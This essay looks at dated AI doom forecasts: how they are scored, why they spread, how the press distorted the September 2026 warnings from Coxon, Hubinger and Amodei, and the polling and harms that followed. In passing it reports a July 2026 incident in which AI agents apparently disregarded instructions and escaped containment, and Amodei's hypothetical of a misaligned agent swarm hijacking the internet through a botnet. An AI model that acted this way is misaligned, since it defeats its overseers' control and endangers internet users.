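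It helps if forecasters gave a probability at the start, such as 30%, that they can compare with the result. If they said "it will happen", they can only be wrong or make excuses. It also helps if they said beforehand what would change their mind, because otherwise they can decide afterwards that a bombing three months late counts as a correct prediction. If they publish their reasons, other people can find the mistakes.

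Forecast dates should also move both earlier and later. This test applies only before the date passes, because anyone who still believes afterward has to choose a later one. Miller published his reasoning and eventually admitted his error, which many pundits don't do, but he gave no probabilities and only ever moved his dates later. The *AI 2027* forecasters do better because they publish ranges and reasons and have moved their medians both ways. However, they have also changed the event they forecast, which makes their record harder to score.

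### Scoring a forecast

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better. If someone gives an event a 90% chance and it doesn't happen, the score is 0.9², or 0.81. A 20% forecast would score only 0.04. Ege Erdil gave a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, so he will score 0.04 if there isn't one and 0.64 if there is.

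One result is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, but over many forecasts the score penalizes people who keep postponing a confident date. Suppose one person says every January that there is a 90% chance of superintelligence that year, another says 10%, and it arrives in the tenth year. The first person scores far better in that final year, 0.01 against 0.81 (lower is better), but averages 0.73 over the ten years, compared with 0.09 for the second.

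The score works only if people can agree whether the event happened. Nobody could score Edson's claim about the heavenly sanctuary, and predictions of superintelligence could be similarly hard to score unless forecasters define the term more exactly.

### Is belief in superintelligence a religion?

Some critics put AI forecasts in the same category as Miller's and Camping's predictions. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, makes the comparison most fully in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He found that popular books by roboticists and futurists, including Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, follow the same pattern as Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing: the present world is deeply unsatisfying, a perfect one is coming, and people will enter it in new bodies. In the AI version, these bodies are machines that will hold copies of human minds.

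A person who has built a career around the arrival of superintelligence has something to lose if it doesn't come, as Laughead did, and may be tempted by the same excuses. It is therefore worth checking how such people treat their failed forecasts.

The resemblance to religious prophecy doesn't show that the forecasts are false. Geraci was describing where ideas come from and what they do for people, and a prediction can resemble a religious one and still come true. Finding out whether AI will soon automate AI research requires looking at what AI can do. Sceptics can rerun tests of those abilities a month later and could get a different result, whereas Miller's followers had no such test.

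Evidence that a danger is real doesn't show that it will arrive on a particular date. Jensen's followers hid from nuclear war in April 1980. The danger was real, since the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads between them, but the followers got the day from Bible prophecies and the measurements of pyramids.

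## Why do exact dates spread, and what does the fear do?

Unlike Miller's followers, many people who forward a frightening date only half believe it. Psychologists and economists have learned a lot about why people share such claims, although little of their research is about dates.

### Which dangers frighten people

*Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, reviews surveys in which people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new each one was and how much control they had over it. The ratings mostly reflected two factors. Slovic called one dread, which is highest for dangers that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The other was unfamiliarity, which is highest for dangers that are new, invisible or poorly understood. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

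Experts ranked hazards mainly by how many deaths each one causes. Members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students both ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th.

An AI that escapes its makers would rank high on both factors, since people have never seen one and couldn't be sure of stopping it. The fear can still be reasonable. Slovic thought the public was considering things that a death count leaves out, such as whether the people at risk had any choice. The two factors explain average fears better than individual ones. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg later found that they account for only about a fifth of the differences between people's fears.

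### How a fear grows as people pass it on

The geographer Roger Kasperson, with Slovic and others, asked in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988) why some small accidents have huge consequences. They likened scientists, journalists, officials and friends to amplifiers, because each chooses what news of a danger to repeat and can make the danger seem greater or smaller. The public's reaction then has consequences of its own. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody directly, but it led to stricter rules and changed the industry far beyond Pennsylvania.

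This is more a framework than a theory, and it is hard to test because it can explain a loud reaction and a quiet one equally well. One attempt to test it, by Ortwin Renn and colleagues in 1992, compared 128 hazard events and found that the public response depended more on how many people were exposed than on how badly anyone was hurt. The OpenAI containment incident of July 2026 fits that finding, since it injured nobody but involved the internet, which almost everyone uses.

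In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how belief in a danger can spread through repetition. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. Each person who mentions a danger makes it easier to recall, so the next person finds it more plausible and mentions it too. Some people join in because they assume the others know something, and some keep their doubts to themselves to avoid seeming callous or ignorant. Kuran and Sunstein called people who start or feed such a cascade on purpose "availability entrepreneurs".

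Their evidence came from case histories, such as the 1989 scare over Alar, a chemical used on apples, and it's easy to pick cases that fit. But an experiment also supports the general idea. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let about 14,000 people download unknown songs from a website, and divided many of them into eight groups that could see only their own group's download counts. Seeing the counts made popular songs more popular, and different songs came out on top in different groups. If rumours spread the same way, it may be largely chance that makes one date more famous than others.

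### Does false news travel faster?

The best-known evidence that false claims spread faster than true ones is *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018), by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral. They traced about 126,000 chains of reposts on Twitter from 2006 to 2017, about claims that fact-checking organisations had judged true or false. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people, and users were 70% more likely to repost a false claim. Automated accounts spread true and false claims about equally, so people were responsible for the difference. The false claims were also more novel, and replies to them showed more surprise and disgust.

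Later work has narrowed the finding. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander (2021) compared true and false chains of the same size and found that the differences in their shape largely disappeared. False claims still reached more people, but they seemed to spread in the same way as true ones and to be only slightly more infectious. The sample also leaves out true stories that drew little interest, because fact-checkers choose claims that are already attracting attention. The original study therefore shows that fact-checked false rumours spread more than fact-checked true ones on one website, but it doesn't show that false news generally spreads more than true news.

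### What a date adds

An exact date sets a deadline for passing on a warning. Someone who hears on the 15th about a disaster on the 17th has two days to tell anyone, so they feel pressure to forward the message before checking it. Forwarding takes seconds and might protect a friend if the story is true, so even someone who thinks the chance is 1% may do it.

Many people don't estimate the chance at all. In experiments that Gordon Pennycook and colleagues published in 2021, participants said they would consider sharing 37% of the false headlines that suited their politics, but a separate group asked to judge accuracy rated only 18% of such headlines as accurate. Reminding people to think about accuracy somewhat improved the quality of what they shared.

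A countdown also gives people something new to post every day, even when nothing has happened. A specific claim sounds better informed than a vague one. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The average answer was 0.14%. A second group gave an average of 0.47% to the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would break off relations. An invasion and a break in relations can't be more likely than a break in relations alone, but the added detail made the story easier to imagine. In the same way, "the AI gets out on the 17th" can't be more likely than "the AI gets out this month".

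It is less clear that a near date frightens people more than a distant one. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment that the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI that could replace workers in many professions to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth group read no date. Only the 2060 group became significantly more worried about losing their jobs, perhaps because a distant forecast seemed more believable. The university's account also states that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with that result. Either way, the effect was small, and support for retraining schemes or a basic income barely changed.

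Losing a job to AI in a given year is very different from a catastrophe on a particular day, and nobody seems to have run the same experiment with a single day. The case that exact dates help rumours spread therefore rests mostly on inference from other findings. That inference is plausible, but a date may do more to make people share a claim than to make them believe it.

### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

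Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected Coxon's posts and the replies from others in the industry. Less than an hour and a half after Coxon's warning, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%. By the time Zeteo published two days later, the two posts had about 64 million views by X's count. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more guarded and said he didn't know his probability of literal extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate.

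This looks a lot like a cascade, in which each person who spoke made it easier for the next. The later speakers could still have been sincere. If they had kept quiet for fear of their employers or of sounding strange, Coxon's post may have led them to say what they already thought. But they aren't nine independent sources, since most of them worked at the same few companies and had presumably heard the same arguments.

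The two most-viewed posts contain different claims. Coxon reported what other people believe could happen by about 2030 and gave no probability, while Hubinger gave a 10% probability for a ten-year period ending in 2036. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date and attributed both to Coxon. If we spread Hubinger's 10% evenly over the ten years, only about 4 percentage points fall before the end of 2030, so the headline more than doubled the risk for that period. Chen gave Hubinger's figure correctly later in the article.

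The next day, Coxon gave a number himself in an interview with the celebrity news site TMZ, estimating a 10% chance of human extinction in the next ten years if AI companies don't get things under control. TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026) put this under the heading "Here's How Much Time We Have!!!", although Coxon hadn't predicted when extinction would happen. His estimate implied a 90% chance that it wouldn't happen in those ten years.

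Other outlets were closer. *AI Insider Says 'Superintelligence' Could Wipe Out Humanity by 2030* (Charles, 2026) kept the "could". *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) kept it too, but said "within the decade", which a reader could take to mean 2030 or 2036.

### What Dario Amodei wrote

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. News reports turned one sentence of it into a prediction that AI would take over the internet within a year.

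*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a hypothetical swarm of AI agents with greater abilities than those in OpenAI's July incident and a similar disregard for instructions. Given how fast AI was improving, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm "could be capable of" seizing the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

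Journalists reported the story within a day. Stan Choe covered it for the Associated Press in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026), and Ben Berkowitz covered it for Axios in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (2026). The Indian film and politics site Gulte published Kumar's *AI Will Take Over The Internet In 12 Months* (2026).

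| Who | The wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A worry that a more capable, misaligned swarm "could be capable of" it in 6–12 months | |
| Choe | Without a slowdown, AI "could be capable of" it within six to 12 months | Very little |
| Berkowitz | Swarms could do it "as soon as six months from now" | The later end of the range has gone, and so has the condition |
| Kumar | "AI Will Take Over The Internet In 12 Months" | A worry about a possible ability has become a definite event |

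Only Kumar changed "could" to "will", and only in the headline. The article kept the "could" and the full range. The Star had done the same earlier in the year, running the headline *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here* above an article that quoted Musk's Davos forecast, in which he said only that it "might" happen. Many people read only the headline, so they miss the more careful wording in the article.

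In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), the technology writer Karl Bode says he thinks the problem went far beyond headlines. He accuses the press of telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone. This accusation is unfair to reporters like Choe, who repeated Amodei's claim accurately. The more common errors in these examples were dropping a condition or merging two people's numbers, which readers can catch only by finding the original.

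Amodei's window runs from March to September 2027, counting from the day he published. It hasn't opened yet, so nobody can say whether his warning is right.

### Who gains

People who earn money from attention have the most obvious reason to post a date. X, for example, pays some account holders based on how much other users engage with their posts. They lose little if the date is wrong, because they can delete the post on the 18th and start again.

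Others show the danger on video. In September, Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) examined a series of videos in which a humanoid robot in a blue hospital gown runs from the police through a city centre. People had made many of them with AI, as part of a viral trend for showing technology out of control. One post said, "This isn't staged." In one clip the road is marked "ARECN", with the R upside down, and in another a corner shop is called "Policeice". The videos include slapstick, such as an overturned popcorn cart and a goal celebration, so not everyone who shared them can have been fooled. But someone who had read about Coxon that week and then saw one of these videos might well have connected the two.

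People with something to sell join in a little later. The clearest case was the crypto promoters who used the 17 November rumour. In September, Investment Watch Blog, which sells subscriptions and offers "market signals", listed Amodei's warning under a headline about "God in a box". But having something to sell doesn't always make a person less accurate. Mark (2026) wrote in *AI TRIGGER* that AI "may be able" to seize control of the internet, which is closer to the original than Gulte's headline.

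Critics make the same accusation against AI companies. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes an essay by James O'Sullivan of University College Cork, who points out that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it. He argues that if everyone accepts that it is coming, investors fund it, governments hesitate to regulate their national champions, and nobody asks whether to build it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei may be sincere but notes that Anthropic was winning the race he wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

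The evidence on motive is mixed. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would delay its share sale until 2027 to concentrate on safety, and AI stocks fell during the week of warnings. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. But Anthropic went public in November, in what the Associated Press called the biggest such offering ever, so the warnings can't have deterred investors for long.

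Campaigners also gain members and donations from fear, and sceptics gain readers by mocking it. Bode's article opens with a request for paid subscriptions. Almost everyone who writes about the subject stands to gain something from it, so a writer's motive is very weak evidence about whether a claim is true.

Philip Ball goes further in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), arguing that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators and that most of their predictions have been wrong. He has a point about dates, which insiders have often put far too early or far too late. He is less convincing about present dangers, because staff see unreleased models and internal incidents before anyone else does.

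### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The objection in Ball's title had been made before. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* discusses that editorial.

Natasha Lennard made the strongest recent version of the argument in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (The Intercept, 2026). Whether or not the executives believe their own warnings, she writes, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with harms that AI already causes. She found the timing of the warnings suspicious because they came just as people across the political spectrum were uniting against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

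Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, had already tested part of this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. In the later studies, they also rated how likely and how serious the harms would be.

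The doomsday headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first study, concern about AI's ability to cause those harms rose a little. People considered present harms more likely than extinction, whatever they had read.

One result went the other way. In the second study, people who had read the doomsday headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third and largest study found no such effect.

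This is good evidence that a person can worry about both at once, but it doesn't fully answer Lennard. Reading five headlines in one sitting is very different from seeing several weeks of front pages. The experiments also measured what the public worries about, while her complaint is about what executives and politicians get to avoid. Even if voters can worry about both, a senator can hold only a limited number of hearings. To test her complaint, someone would have to compare hearings, laws and research funding before and after September 2026.

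Some people on the political left reject the choice. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) responded to the same news Lennard was discussing by calling for both fear and aggressive regulation.

### How frightened are people?

Worry about AI was common before September. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, and 10% said they were more excited than concerned.

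The clearest trend in concern about extinction is political. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares Americans' concern about that outcome with survey answers from 2023.

| Concerned about AI ending humanity | 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

Three years ago the two groups felt similarly. A separate poll for The Economist, taken from 18 to 21 September, found a similar divide. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, along with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. Dread alone can't explain the divide, because a runaway AI would endanger both parties equally. People probably also take cues from those they trust, as the amplification framework would suggest.

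Poll results about fear of AI depend a lot on how the question is worded. In YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026), a poll question from 10 September, people in Britain had to choose whether the end of humanity through AI was realistic or unrealistic. Someone who thinks the chance is 2% could truthfully answer "realistic" and not be worried. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity, but people can accept that possibility without being terrified.

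People's behaviour suggests the same, as YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that about half of Britons use AI every week anyway. None of these questions mentioned a date, so the polls can't show how many people expect something to happen on a particular day.

Newcomers to the subject seem most likely to become more worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after an event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unchecked AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the topic beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the self-described experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it. The respondents chose to attend the event, so we can't infer the general public's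 estimates from theirs. But the difference between newcomers and experts fits what many people will have felt in September, when they first encountered the whole argument, within a single week.

### What the fear has cost

Most of the well-documented harm comes from dates that had nothing to do with AI. Many people believed the Maya calendar marked 21 December 2012 as the end of the world. Before that date, the NASA scientist David Morrison answered letters from the public. He said that at least once a week he heard from a young person, sometimes as young as 11, who was ill with worry or thinking about suicide.

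In September 2008, BBC News reported the suicide of a 16-year-old girl in central India. Her father said she had been watching television programmes about claims that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would end the world when scientists switched it on that week. A suicide rarely has a single cause, and this explanation comes from her family, but her death is a reason not to treat such rumours as harmless. A doctor or a crisis line can help anyone whose fear of a date has become that severe, whether or not they believe the prediction.

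Fear of AI has mostly led people to change their long-term plans. *Forbes* reported in 2025 that a student had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because she feared AI might kill her before she could graduate. She went to work in AI safety. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It*, told *The Atlantic* the same year that he doesn't pay into a retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around.

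Soares's choice is at least consistent with his very high estimate of the danger. It would make little sense for someone who accepts Hubinger's or Coxon's figure, because a risk a little above 10% over ten years leaves nearly a 90% chance of needing the pension.

Fear of a technology has also led to violence. In 2020 people in Britain set fire to dozens of mobile phone masts after a false story linked 5G networks to the coronavirus. A court jailed one man in Merseyside for three years after hearing that he had been reading such theories online. That story had no date attached, and a deadline might make an attack more likely, since someone who believes only days remain has less reason to wait for a petition or an election, but that is speculation.

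### Do false dates weaken real warnings?

The best evidence that false alarms can kill comes from tornado warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied tornadoes in the United States from 1986 to 2004. About three-quarters of tornado warnings are false alarms. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false-alarm rate, even after Simmons and Sutter allowed for other differences such as the strength of the storm. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate went with 12% to 29% more deaths.

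They inferred from the deaths that people had stopped taking shelter, and surveys only partly support that inference. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action, but that residents had little idea how many false alarms their county had. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern states and found no link between a county's false-alarm rate and whether people protected themselves.

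Even if the effect is real, it applies only partly to AI predictions. Tornado warnings all come from one agency, so each false alarm gives people a reason to doubt the next warning. An anonymous account's failed date is no reason to doubt METR or an engineer with documents, but people will doubt them anyway if all they remember is that "they" said AI would get out in November and nothing happened. Headlines that make a claim sound firmer than it was could do real damage here. If the internet is still working in September 2027, many people will recall Amodei saying that AI would take it over, though he never said that.

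There is little sign of such fatigue so far. Concern among American liberals rose sharply over three years in which dates predicted by Musk and others proved wrong. Members of the Montana sect did tire of their leaders' predictions, but they had heard many of them from the same two men.

A warning can also be wrong most of the time and still deserve a response. Weather forecasters use a simple rule:

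act if: chance of the event > cost of acting ÷ loss avoided

Going down to the basement takes a quarter of an hour and may save a life, so a tornado warning is worth heeding even when a tornado is unlikely to hit. Suppose instead that someone urges you to empty a savings account before a certain day, at a penalty of $1,000, to avoid losing $50,000. That is worth doing only if the chance of losing the money is above 2%. On Ege Erdil's odds, an anonymous post raises the chance of an intelligence explosion on a named day to roughly 0.12%, and the explosion would then also have to wipe out your savings. Keeping three days' food and water at home is cheap and useful in many emergencies, so it makes sense whether or not anyone has named a date.

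### The case for naming a year

Forecasters still have good reason to give years. A year with a probability attached lets a government decide whether a law can wait until after the next election, and lets everyone see later who was right. A warning like "AI may one day be dangerous" is too vague to plan around and can never be proved wrong.

A warning is more useful still if it includes something people can do. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon's viral posts left out what people should do about the threat. Research by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) supports this complaint. They combined the results of 127 papers on messages meant to frighten people into changing their behaviour. On average, the messages worked moderately well, and they worked better when they included something people could do.

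By that standard, Amodei's essay was a better warning than most coverage of it. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and he asked governments to require the same of other companies. He argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. Seventeen days later, six companies signed the White House accord on AI safety, though it's hard to know how much the September warnings influenced their decision.

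His 6-to-12-month figure is harder to check than it looks, because he wrote that a swarm could be *capable* of taking over the internet. If none has done so by September 2027, he could still be right. Evaluators would have to test whether the best models of the time could do it inside a closed copy of a network. Hubinger's 10% is even harder to check, because he too expects humanity to survive until 2036, and nobody would be left to check the forecast if it didn't. Musk's January prediction, whose first deadline is the end of this month, would be easier to check once people agree on what "smarter than any human" means.
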